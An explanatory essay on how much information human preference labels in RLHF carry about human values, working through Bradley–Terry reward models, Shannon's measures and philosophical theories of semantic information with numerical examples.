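# How much human feedback tells a learner about human values

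## Human feedback and the measurement of information

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. A designer has to write the *reward function*, the rule that scores how good each outcome is, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward function would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple one would often reward behaviour that fits the rule without giving people what they want. Christiano and colleagues instead asked people which of two attempts they preferred and had the machine infer a reward function from the answers.

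A *feedback signal* is anything a person does that a learner treats as evidence of what the person wants, such as a choice, a score, a worked example or a comment. The *target* is the person's values or intended goal, which the learner has to find out. How much the learner can find out from a signal depends partly on the quantity of information it carries about the target. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) introduced a mathematical theory of that quantity and founded the study of information, for use in telephone and telegraph engineering.

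### How people supply feedback

The most common form of human feedback is a comparison. An annotator, often a paid contractor, reads a prompt and two answers from a model and marks the better one. The record of that choice is a *preference label*. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point preference scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that doesn't allow ties. Developers who record the strength of a preference often reduce it to A or B before training the reward model.

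Christiano and colleagues had contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

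A label of this kind shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the alternative on the screen. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, and both may be wrong.

A rating evaluates a single answer, such as with a score from 1 to 5 or a thumbs-up from a user. Developers can turn ratings into preference labels by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. This discards the size of the gap between ratings, so a 5 paired with a 4 yields the same label as a 5 paired with a 1.

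In a demonstration the person does the task, such as writing an ideal answer. The learner can copy the behaviour directly, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain the behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several drawbacks of demonstrations. They generally do not determine a unique reward function, good ones are not always available, a learner struggles to outperform its teacher, and people often do not act in the way they would want a machine to act. Comparisons avoid some of these problems, because people can recognise a good backflip without being able to perform one.

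Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Outsiders also don't know the balance between human labels and labels from other AI systems in the latest models.

### From labels to a trained model

According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI takes a pre-trained base model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. Demonstrations enter at the fine-tuning stage, while preference labels usually enter through a *reward model*, which is trained to estimate a reward function from feedback.

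To fit one, the developer needs an *observation model*: an assumption about how the target gives rise to feedback, and so about how a learner should read the feedback. The standard choice for labels is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assigns each answer a score r and makes the chance of choosing an answer rise with its advantage:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

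If the two answers have equal scores, annotators choose A half the time. If A is ahead by 1.1, then exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and annotators choose A with probability 1/1.33, or 0.75. (The exact gap for 0.75 is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.0986.) A gap of 2.2 raises the probability to 90%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities. Labels can therefore show how far one answer scores above another, but not whether either is good in absolute terms.

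Lambert explains that the developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. The resulting model scores both answers in each recorded pair. Training then adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected). The penalty for a pair is −ln 0.75, or 0.29, if the model scores the chosen answer 1.1 higher than the rejected one, and −ln 0.25, or 1.39, if it scores the chosen answer 1.1 lower.

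Suppose a hundred annotators compare the same two answers and 75 choose A. The total penalty is lowest when the gap is again 1.1, the value at which the formula gives 75%. The fitted strength of a preference therefore depends on how often people disagree. If the vote is unanimous, the fitted gap grows without limit, and if it is evenly split, the gap is zero, however strongly any single annotator felt.

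Once there is a reward model, the developer has the language model write responses to many prompts, scores each response with the reward model, and updates the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. People don't have to read most of these responses. Christiano and colleagues ran the stages at the same time, so the agent kept acting while people compared clips and the reward model was updated on the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model estimated the reward for the rest.

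Developers still use human feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection", and the company's *Public Summary of Training Content* for the same model (2026) lists preference data used in reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names user interactions and data made with experienced professionals.

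### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Shannon's basic quantity is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If a variable X takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin certain to land heads has none. A coin that lands heads 75% of the time has 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits. For a variable with two values, H(0.75) is shorthand for this last figure.

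Observing one variable can reduce uncertainty about another. Write H(X|Y) for the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone has seen Y. The *mutual information* between the two is the average reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Shannon showed with an example why counting errors gives the wrong figure for how much information a noisy line transmits. The line sends 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips one digit in a hundred. It transmits 919 bits of information a second, not the 990 left after subtracting the errors, because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty removes 0.081 bits per digit. If noise flips half the digits, half still arrive correct by luck, but the line transmits no information, and the recipient would do as well by tossing a coin.

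The same arithmetic applies to a preference label. If two answers are equally likely to be the better one, the learner starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the label picks the better answer 75% of the time, whichever it is, the learner then gives 75% probability to the labeled answer and 25% to the other, which leaves 0.81 bits. The label has therefore conveyed 1 − H(0.75), or about 0.19 bits. A thousand such labels, each on a separate pair, include about 750 correct verdicts and convey about 189 bits.

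The label's entropy is one bit, because it comes out A or B equally often. Entropy measures how variable the label is, and most of the variation here is noise. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two calculations. The figures below assume that the learner knows the size of the reward gap but not which answer has the higher reward.

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better answer | Entropy of the label | Information about which is better |
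|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.4 | 60% | 1 bit | 0.03 bits |
| 1.1 | 75% | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
| 2.2 | 90% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 4.6 | 99% | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |

The information in a label also depends on what the learner already believed. If the learner already gave A a 90% chance of being the better answer, a label from the same 75%-accurate annotator supplies only 0.07 bits. Repeated labels on the same pair also add less each time, because they partly overlap. Two independent labels on an evenly balanced pair yield 0.33 bits in total rather than 0.38.

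*Channel capacity* is the most mutual information that one use of a channel can carry:

C = max I(X;Y)

where the maximum runs over all the ways of distributing the inputs. For an annotator who errs one time in four regardless of which answer is better, the maximum falls where both are equally likely, so the capacity is the same 0.19 bits. Shannon proved that a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired, given suitable coding, and that no code achieves this above it. (The argument that human judgement is too narrow a channel for supervising AI rests on this quantity.) The theorem assumes a sender who encodes messages to suit the noise. Annotators who click on the better answer are not doing that, though a developer can get some of the benefit by choosing the questions well.

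### What the measure leaves out

Shannon deliberately set meaning aside. He wrote that messages often refer to things in the world, but "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." An engineer has to build a system that works for every message someone might select, so the design depends on the set of possible messages and their probabilities. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, from the essay published with Shannon's theory in book form, Weaver warned readers not to confuse information with meaning, since a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain equal amounts of information. He added that the engineering might still matter to the semantics. That seems right for feedback, because a label with no mutual information with the target cannot teach a learner anything about it.

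A learner that has to act on feedback still needs to know what the feedback is about, whether it is true, and what determines how to interpret it.

Calculating I(target; feedback), the mutual information between the target and the feedback, requires a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of the two. The worked example stipulated one by declaring the label right 75% of the time. A real dataset contains the feedback but never the target, so it cannot by itself show what the feedback is about. Suppose that annotators pick the longer answer 75% of the time and that length has nothing to do with quality. Each label then carries 0.19 bits about length and none about quality, though the column of As and Bs looks the same as in the worked example. Such a bias is realistic, since Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases in preference data.

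Mutual information also does not depend on whether the labels are correct. If an annotator misreads the instructions and marks the worse answer every time, each label still carries a full bit about which answer is better, the same as a perfect annotator's. Shannon would class this as distortion, which a receiver can undo by reversing it. A learner that knows the labels are reversed loses nothing, while one that takes them at face value becomes certain of the wrong answer, even though the mutual information is the same in both cases.

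The 75% annotator's labels help on average, but one in four moves the learner away from the truth. When the annotator is right, the learner's probability for the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. When the annotator is wrong, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a loss of one bit. The average gain is therefore 0.75 × 0.58 − 0.25 × 1, or 0.19 bits. Philosophers who explain a signal's content in terms of probability and truth have had to decide what a wrong label means.

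Shannon's receiver ordinarily inverts the transmitter's operation, which engineers can arrange because they design both ends. Nobody designed the human annotator, so the learner has to interpret labels through an assumed observation model, and different models extract different rewards from the same labels. Christiano and colleagues, for example, adjusted the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that human raters make some slips however large the difference between two clips. If 75% of annotators choose clip A, the plain model gives a reward gap of 1.10 and the adjusted model gives 1.25. If 95% choose A, the plain model gives 2.9, while in the adjusted model random answers account for all the dissent, so the gap has no upper limit. Collecting more labels on that pair would fix the percentage more exactly, but it would not show which model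 is right.

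## Theories that tie a signal's content to probability and truth

A few years after Shannon's paper, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) complained in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* that people were drawing conclusions about meaning from his theory, which officially ignored meaning. They proposed a separate theory of what a sentence conveys, and other philosophers have since offered rivals. The main rivals define a signal's content by how it changes the probabilities of possible states of the world, or by how its message compares with the truth. Their proponents disagree about whether a signal must make something certain to carry information about it, and about whether a false signal carries any information. Both disputes bear on preference labels, which almost never make anything certain and sometimes mislead.

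### One label and four hypotheses

Suppose a rater cares most about one of four qualities in an answer: accuracy, brevity, confidence or warmth. The learner starts with a probability of 1/4 for each. The rater then compares a short wrong answer with a long right one and prefers the short one. According to the learner's observation model, a rater who cares most about accuracy makes this choice 20% of the time, perhaps by missing the error. A rater who cares most about brevity makes it 90% of the time, and one who cares most about confidence or warmth makes it 50% of the time.

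The overall chance of the choice is the average of these four figures, 0.525. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the choice under that hypothesis and divides by 0.525, so the probability of accuracy falls to 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.525, or about 0.10.

| What the rater cares about most | Probability before | Chance of this choice | Probability after | log₂(after/before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
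| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −1.39 |
| Brevity | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.43 | +0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| Warmth | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.24 | −0.07 |

The learner's uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1.83, so the label supplies about 0.17 bits. The opposite choice would have supplied 0.24 bits. The mutual information is the average over both choices, 0.20 bits.

Suppose the rater does care most about accuracy and missed the error. The label still supplies 0.17 bits, but it lowers the probability the learner assigns to the truth from 0.25 to 0.10.

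### Content as excluded possibilities

Carnap and Bar-Hillel dealt only with declarative sentences. They defined a sentence's content as the set of possibilities it excludes. They imagined a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, which allows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 results. The sentence "the first person is a young man and the second a young woman" fits four of those results, one for each possible description of the third person, and excludes the other 60.

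They offered two measures of how much a sentence s conveys:

cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ p(s)

Here p is a *logical probability*, which comes from the structure of the language and not from how often things happen. If all 64 results are equally likely, the census sentence has a probability of 4/64, a cont of about 0.94 and an inf of 4 bits.

The two measures exist because intuitions about how information adds up conflict. Learning that the first person is male has a cont of 0.5. Learning next that the second is young adds only 0.25, and a third, unrelated fact adds 0.125, though each seems equally informative. With inf, each fact adds one bit. But two sentences together can have a higher inf than the sum of their separate values, which never happens with cont. In one of the report's examples, each of two sentences narrows 64 possibilities to 32, so each conveys one bit. The two sets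 of 32 have only one member in common, so together the sentences convey six bits.

Applying these theories to a preference label requires turning the label into a sentence. The safest choice is "the rater preferred the short answer". Its probability was 0.525, so its cont is 0.475 and its inf is 0.93 bits. Nearly all of that information is about the click itself. The sentence rules out a preference for the long answer but none of the four hypotheses about what the rater values.

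Carnap and Bar-Hillel had another quantity for this situation, the *amount of specification*, which is the drop in uncertainty about one question from learning the answer to another. They illustrated it with an intelligence test. Before the test, Jones has a 1/4 chance of being bright, 1/2 of being average and 1/4 of being dull, so the uncertainty is 1.5 bits. A high score rules out dull and a low score rules out bright, and either one removes half a bit. A middling score leaves all three probabilities unchanged, so it removes nothing. They called the test "a pretty poor one", since on average it removes only 0.25 of the 1.5 bits.

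Applying the same calculation to the rater gives 0.17 bits for this label and 0.20 bits on average. The average amount of specification is again mutual information, calculated with logical probabilities instead of frequencies.

Specification can be negative for a single result. Suppose the learner had started out 70% sure that the rater cared most about accuracy, with 10% on each alternative. The same label would lower that 70% to 42% and raise the learner's uncertainty from 1.36 bits to 1.86. The learner knows less in one sense, but if the rater cares most about brevity, becoming less sure about accuracy is progress.

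Cont and inf do not depend on whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence that excludes many possibilities counts as highly informative. A contradiction excludes every possibility, so it has a cont of 1 and an infinite inf. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, writing that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". A logical or arithmetical truth such as 17 × 19 = 323 excludes no possibilities and conveys no information, at least to an ideal receiver who knows all of mathematics.

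Preference data can contain contradictions of this kind. Suppose a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each label asserted a fact about one fixed ranking, the first two would rule out all but one of the six possible rankings, and the third would rule out that one too. The three labels would then convey infinite information as measured by inf, even though no ranking fits them. A Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem because it gives every choice some probability and so treats the cycle as noise.

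### Information as certainty

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, wanted a concept of information that could explain knowledge. He thought Shannon's averages unsuitable, because content belongs to individual signals. One can average the amounts of information in the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married, but the average does not reveal what either message was. His definition sets a strict condition:

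A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone.

Here k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. So nothing can carry the information that s is F unless s is F. Dretske held that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

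He gave three reasons for requiring certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red and the information that it is large, at 0.91 each, but not the information that it is both. Second, information could be lost in copying. If C carries the information that B happened, and B carries the information that A happened, then C should carry the information that A happened, but two links at 0.91 can leave the probability of A given C below 0.9. Third, someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know that it is red, so a probability of 0.94 seems too low to count as having the information.

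By this standard, the rater's label carries no information about what the rater values, since none of the four probabilities reaches 1. More labels of the same kind would not change this. If the rater made the same choice in ten such comparisons, with independent slips each time, the probability that the rater values brevity would rise only to 99.4%. The label does carry the information that the rater clicked on the short answer, provided that the software cannot fail.

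Background knowledge can change this conclusion. In one of Dretske's examples, a chess player learns that an opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If the player already knows that the opponent's own pieces occupy all but one of the other squares the knight could have moved to, the same signal carries the information that the knight is on the remaining one. Similarly, suppose the learner knew that the rater cared about either accuracy or brevity, and that raters who care about accuracy never choose a wrong answer. It could then conclude from a single label favoring a wrong answer that the rater cared about brevity. Developers can rarely assume anything that strong about real annotators.

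In *Probability and information*, Suppes thought the requirement of a probability of 1 was mistaken, though not fatal to the general plan. Dretske knew of the worry that hardly any signal would meet this requirement, and replied in part that only relevant alternatives count. That reply is hard to use here because a rater's mistake is a relevant alternative, and Christiano and colleagues included such mistakes in their observation model. A learner that has reached a probability of 99.4% also has a good reason to act, whether or not it has knowledge.

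The point about copying remains useful because information about human values reaches a language model in four steps, from values to judgement, label, reward model and finally the language model. If each step preserved a yes-or-no fact 90% of the time, with independent errors, the language model would match the original values on that fact only about 70% of the time.

### Whether information has to be true

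Floridi (2004), in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, traced the trouble with contradictions to the neglect of truth. In his theory only a true message can be information, and its value depends on how closely it fits the actual situation. He placed every message on a scale of discrepancy, Θ, from −1 to +1. A message that describes the situation exactly has a discrepancy of 0. True messages move towards +1 as they become vaguer, and a tautology, which fits any situation, sits at +1. False messages move towards −1 as they become less accurate, with contradictions at −1. The informativeness of a message is then:

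ι = 1 − Θ²

A perfect description scores 1, while tautologies and contradictions both score 0. If nine people are in a library, "there are ten" is false but close, "there are fifty" is false and far off, and "there is someone in the library" is true but vague.

Because the formula squares Θ, a slightly inaccurate message at −0.1 scores the same 0.99 as a slightly vague one at +0.1. Floridi therefore needs to separate being informative from being information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer for an event that 200 people will attend. A false forecast of 201 guests would help the caterer more than the true forecast of "between 100 and 200", yet only the true forecast qualifies as information. Floridi (2005), in *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, calls false messages "pseudo-information".

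Critics doubt that the measure solves the original problem. Bório de Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, observes that Floridi stipulated the values at the two ends of the scale, so contradictions score 0 because he placed them at −1. Coghill, in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, argues that the theory does not remove the paradox even on its own terms. Other philosophers measure closeness to the truth directly. This also avoids the paradox, but it lets a false statement carry information if it is nearly right.

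Whether the rater's label counts as information depends on which sentence it stands for. It is information if it stands for "The rater preferred the short answer", which is true, but pseudo-information if it stands for "The rater cares most about brevity", which is false in the example, however reasonable the inference was. Calculating Θ also requires knowing what the rater really values, which is what the learner is trying to find out. A researcher could do this with simulated raters whose values they had chosen, but it would still be unclear how far brevity is from accuracy on a scale from −1 to +1.

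A label may not even be a statement. Floridi limited his analysis to declarative content, which excludes orders and instructions. A click on the better answer may be closer to the instruction "give me more like this one", which can be sensible or foolish but not true or false.

The broader dispute is about whether false information is information. Floridi argues that information must be true, and he compares "false information" with "false constable". A male constable is a constable who is male, but a false constable is not a constable. He also argues that if falsehoods counted as information, adding "not" to a true record would not destroy information, and only physical or syntactic changes to a database could reduce the information it contains.

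The philosopher Lundgren replies that false information is still information, just as a false alarm is still an alarm. When two witnesses contradict each other, the jury has two pieces of information and has to decide which is true. On Floridi's view, the jury could not tell which testimony was information until it reached a verdict, and nobody could tell whether today's weather forecast was information until tomorrow. Lundgren also constructs a version of the liar paradox from the sentence "This is not semantic information." If information must be true, and the sentence meets all the other conditions, then it is information if and only if it is not information.

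His solution is to count false messages as information but call a message *informative* only if it is true. A contradiction can then be information without informing anyone. Adding "not" can still turn an informative message into an uninformative one. In *Information and Veridicality*, Fresco and Michael (2016) also argue that the paradox depends either on treating the two notions as the same or on mistaken views about how logic relates to reasoning. They add that the truth requirement is wrong if information is to help explain human cognition.

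The dispute is partly about a word, since both sides accept that false messages exist and affect people. For feedback, the neutral usage is more practical, because a learner has to respond to a label before anyone knows whether it misleads, and misleading labels shape the model along with the rest. Dividing messages into true and false is also too simple. Bório de Medeiros cites an objection from the philosopher Don Fallis that a true representation can produce a false belief. The rater's case is an example, because the record of the choice is accurate but the learner's best guess from it is wrong.

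### Content as a change in probabilities

Brian Skyrms, in his book *Signals* (2010), dropped the requirements of both certainty and truth. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, explains the proposal. Each possible state of the world has a probability independent of the signal, P(state), and a probability given the signal, P(state given signal). The signal's *informational content* is the list, or vector, of

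log₂(P(state given signal) / P(state))

for every state. A positive entry means that the signal made the state more likely, and a negative entry that it made the state less likely. The quantity of information is the average of the entries, weighted by the new probabilities, which mathematicians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The last column of the table is the label's content in this sense: −1.39 for accuracy, +0.78 for brevity, and −0.07 each for confidence and warmth. Weighting the entries by 0.10, 0.43, 0.24 and 0.24 gives the 0.17 bits. A statement that rules out a state is a special case, where the state's probability drops to zero and its entry becomes minus infinity. Skyrms's account therefore covers the statements Carnap and Bar-Hillel described, as well as the far more common signals that only make states more or less likely.

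Skyrms's total equals the amount of specification here only because the learner started with equal probabilities. For the learner who began 70% sure of accuracy, specification was −0.50 bits, but Skyrms's total, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was +0.27 bits. Specification measures how much narrower the learner's beliefs became, while Skyrms's total measures how far they moved and can never be negative.

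The vector is the same whatever the rater actually cares about, so truth matters only when someone compares the vector's entries with the true state. Skyrms does this when he counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a false one. If the rater does care about accuracy, the −1.39 entry measures how far the label moved the learner from the truth, which can't be seen from the overall figure of 0.17.

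Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, and that once it knows this, learning how the probabilities have changed doesn't help it act. He suggests that the content could instead be the list of new probabilities, here 0.10, 0.43, 0.24 and 0.24. The list's distance from the truth is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the actual state. If the rater cares about accuracy, the label moves the learner from 2 bits away from the truth to 3.39 bits away.

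His alternative also has an awkward consequence. A forecast of a 50% chance of rain, when the chance was already 50%, would have a definite content but carry no information. Godfrey-Smith thinks there is probably no need to choose between the two, and both are useful for feedback. A system needs the current probabilities to decide how to answer the next question, while a developer needs the changes in them to find out what one batch of labels contributed, or which labels pushed the system in a bad direction.

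### False signals as negative information

A recent proposal combines several of these ideas in a single number. Lu (2025), in *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications*, keeps Shannon's framework and adds a *truth function*, which states how true a message is of each possible state, from 0 to 1. For "adult" the function jumps from 0 to 1 at the age of 18, while for "elderly" it rises gradually. The receiver combines the truth function with the prior probabilities to predict what the world is like. The information that message y conveys about the actual state x is then:

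I = log₂(P(x given the meaning of y) / P(x))

A message that makes the actual state more probable conveys positive information, and one that makes it less probable conveys negative information.

Dividing the probability of the rater's choice under each hypothesis by the largest of these probabilities gives a truth function for the label that fits the observation model. The label, read as a rough claim about the rater's priorities, is then fully true of brevity, 0.56 true of confidence and warmth, and 0.22 true of accuracy. Its average truth over the four hypotheses, 0.58, plays the role of logical probability. Lu shows that the measure equals Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf minus a penalty for poor fit. Here inf is −log₂ 0.58, or 0.78 bits. If the rater cares most about accuracy, the penalty is −log₂ 0.22, or 2.17 bits, so the label conveys −1.39 bits. If the rater cares most about brevity, there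 is no penalty and the label conveys the full 0.78 bits.

These are the entries of Skyrms's vector, but Lu selects the one for the actual state. Lu's measure therefore requires someone to know the truth, as Floridi's does. It is still easier than Floridi's to apply to feedback, because it needs no scale of distance between values and gives false labels a definite penalty.

Unlike Shannon's mutual information, Lu's average semantic information depends on how the receiver interprets messages. Lu proves that it can never exceed the mutual information and that the two are equal only when the receiver interprets messages as the sender uses them. With the annotator who is right 75% of the time, a learner that correctly treats the labels as 75% reliable receives all 0.19 bits of mutual information from each label. A learner that treats them as 95% reliable gains 0.93 bits when the label is right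 but loses 3.32 when it is wrong. Its average is −0.14 bits, so by this measure it would have done better to ignore the annotator. A developer could estimate such an average from comparisons whose right answer is already known.

### What probability and truth leave open

Mutual information gives a single number for a whole channel. Skyrms's vector shows which hypotheses a particular label favours and by how much. Lu's measure shows whether the resulting change in probabilities helped, given the truth and how the learner interprets the label. Together, these measures can distinguish a label that teaches the learner about the rater from one that misleads it by the same number of bits.

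All of these figures nevertheless depend on an observation model that the theories do not supply. The example assumed that a rater who cares about accuracy prefers the short wrong answer 20% of the time. If the error were hard to spot and the true figure were 60%, the same label would leave the probability of accuracy at 0.24, almost where it started, and that of brevity at only 0.36. The list of hypotheses is also an assumption. If the rater actually prefers answers that match their own opinions, the learner will still divide its probability among the four listed hypotheses (accuracy, brevity, confidence and warmth), however many labels it receives.

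Probabilities also don't settle what a label is about. A rater's choice of a short answer may also be evidence that the rater was in a hurry or could not follow the long one. Dretske accepted that signals carry many pieces of information at once. When Herman says that he won't come to a party, his words mean only that, though they may also carry the information that he dislikes the host or that he speaks English. A reward model has to treat some of what a label reveals as a judgment of the answers and the rest as facts about the rater's circumstances, but the probabilities are of the same kind in both cases. Godfrey-Smith notes that a signal may raise the probability of one state a lot and of another only slightly, while its link to the second explains why sender and receiver keep using it. That link, the signal's functional content, depends on the history of the signal's use as well as on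 the probabilities.

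## Theories that tie a signal's content to its use

If a signal means whatever it correlates with, it can never be false. Philosophers call this the *problem of error*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who mistakes a small fox for a cat. On a crude theory, a belief represents whatever causes beliefs of that type. Cats usually cause Joan's belief, but a fox has now caused it too, so the belief must represent "a cat or a small fox", which makes it true. By the same reasoning, no preference label could be mistaken. If raters choose both accurate answers and confident wrong ones, their labels correlate with "accurate or confidently wrong", so a label favoring a confident wrong answer would still be correct.

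Skyrms's vector of probability changes does not explain how a signal can be false. Birch points out in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that, on Skyrms's account, a signal has propositional content, which can be true or false, only if it lowers the probability of some state to zero. Skyrms also treats probabilities as frequencies, so a probability of zero means that nobody ever sends the signal in that state. But the signal could be false only if somebody did. Several philosophers have therefore looked for a standard of correctness in what senders and receivers use a signal for.

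### Signalling games and functional content

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the usual model, the *signalling game*, in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world but can only send a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and then acts. The action and the state together determine each player's payoff. The sender has a rule that assigns signals to states, and the receiver has a rule that assigns actions to signals. The two rules form a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only its own. Lewis assumed rational players. Skyrms let natural selection or simple learning adjust the rules instead, so the model also applies to animals that cannot reason about each other.

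Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, use this model to define functional content. A signal has functional content only if some selection process keeps the system at equilibrium and the receiver responds differently to that signal than to at least one other. Each party's baseline is the average payoff it would get if the receiver ignored all signals and always took the best single action. For each state in which the sender uses the signal, Shea and colleagues check whether both parties get more than their baseline. If so, they multiply the smaller of the two gains by the probability of that state given the signal. If not, the state gets zero. They then scale the results to add up to 1.

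In one of their cases there are three equally likely states but only two signals. Sender and receiver get the same payoffs:

| State | Action A1 | Action A2 | Action A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| S2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Without signals, the receiver does best by always choosing A3, which gives a baseline average payoff of 4. With two signals, the best arrangement is for the sender to send M1 in S1 and S2 and M2 in S3, and for the receiver to respond to M1 with A1 and to M2 with A3. This raises the average payoff to 7. Given M1, S1 and S2 each have a probability of 0.5, so the informational content of M1 is "S1 or S2". But A1 pays 7 in S1, which is 3 above the baseline, and only 4 in S2, which equals the baseline. The functional content of M1 is therefore S1 alone.

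The result depends on the payoffs. If A1's payoff in S2 were 5, the baseline would still be 4, the gains would be 3 and 1, and the functional content would be 75% S1 and 25% S2. In the original case, if M1 means S1, it is false every time the sender uses it in S2, which is odd because the two parties have identical interests and are doing as well as two signals allow. Shea and colleagues write that false content first appears in a later case, about deception, but this claim does not seem to fit their own definition.

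In the later, more intuitive case, males send a costly signal to attract females, who benefit only from mating with high-quality males. High-quality males always send it and low-quality males sometimes do. At equilibrium, half the signals come from each kind of male, so the probabilities alone do not favour reading the signal as "high quality" or "low quality". Females accept half the signals, and a female who sees one gets an average payoff of 1.5 if the male is high-quality and 0.5 if he is not, against a baseline of 1. Only high-quality males give her a reason to keep responding, so the signal means "high quality" and is false when a low-quality male sends it. If she accepts him, Shea and colleagues call it deception.

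### Content at the nearest perfect code

Birch's account stays closer to probabilities. At a *separating equilibrium*, each state has its own signal, which senders use only in that state. Birch proposes that a signal's propositional content is the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's present state. The signal can then be false, because senders may now use it in states where they would not at that equilibrium.

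His example is the Philip Sidney game, in which an animal that may be needy or healthy can beg a relative for water. Water is worth *a* to a needy animal and a smaller amount *b* to a healthy one. Begging costs *c*, and giving costs the donor *d*, of which the beggar indirectly bears a fraction *r* because the two are related. Honest begging requires that

a ≥ c + rd ≥ b

so that begging pays for the needy but not for the healthy. Suppose *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.5, *d* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.5. If begging costs 0.3, the total cost is 0.45, so healthy animals gain by begging and some of them will. Raising the cost of begging to 0.4 makes the total 0.55 and removes the temptation. Because such a small change would make begging honest, Birch can say that begging means "I am needy" and that a healthy beggar is sending a false signal.

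A version of the same game is a problem for Shea and colleagues' account. At some of its separating equilibria, both animals are worse off than if the receiver ignored begging. No state then yields a payoff above the baseline, so on their account the signals have no functional content, even though they match the states perfectly. Shea and colleagues suggest measuring the baseline more locally, but leave the problem open.

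Birch's account may assign no content even where communication is almost perfect. With 100 states and 99 signals, for example, many separating equilibria may be equally near. A deeper problem is how to divide the world into states. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard alarm for a cheetah. That alarm is false if leopards and cheetahs are separate states, but true if "large cat" is a single state. Birch offers no solution, and notes that every information-based theory of content faces some form of this problem.

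Preference labels face the same problem. A label that favours a plausible falsehood is wrong if "accurate" and "looks accurate to the rater" are separate states, but correct if a developer treats them as one. In that case, the developer may never be able to tell from the data that anything is missing.

### What a symbol was selected for

*Teleosemantics* explains content in terms of function. Neander defines the function of a bodily part as whatever earlier parts of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. A part can therefore have a function it fails to perform, and teleosemantic theories use this to explain how a representation can be wrong.

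Millikan applies the idea to a producer and a consumer of signals. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive for cover. For Millikan, the content of the splash is what had to be true on the past occasions when diving helped beavers survive. There had to be danger nearby, so the splash means danger at that place and time. It would still mean this if most splashes were false alarms, as long as the true ones helped often enough. This is an advantage over Dretske's original theory, which required a signal to make its content certain.

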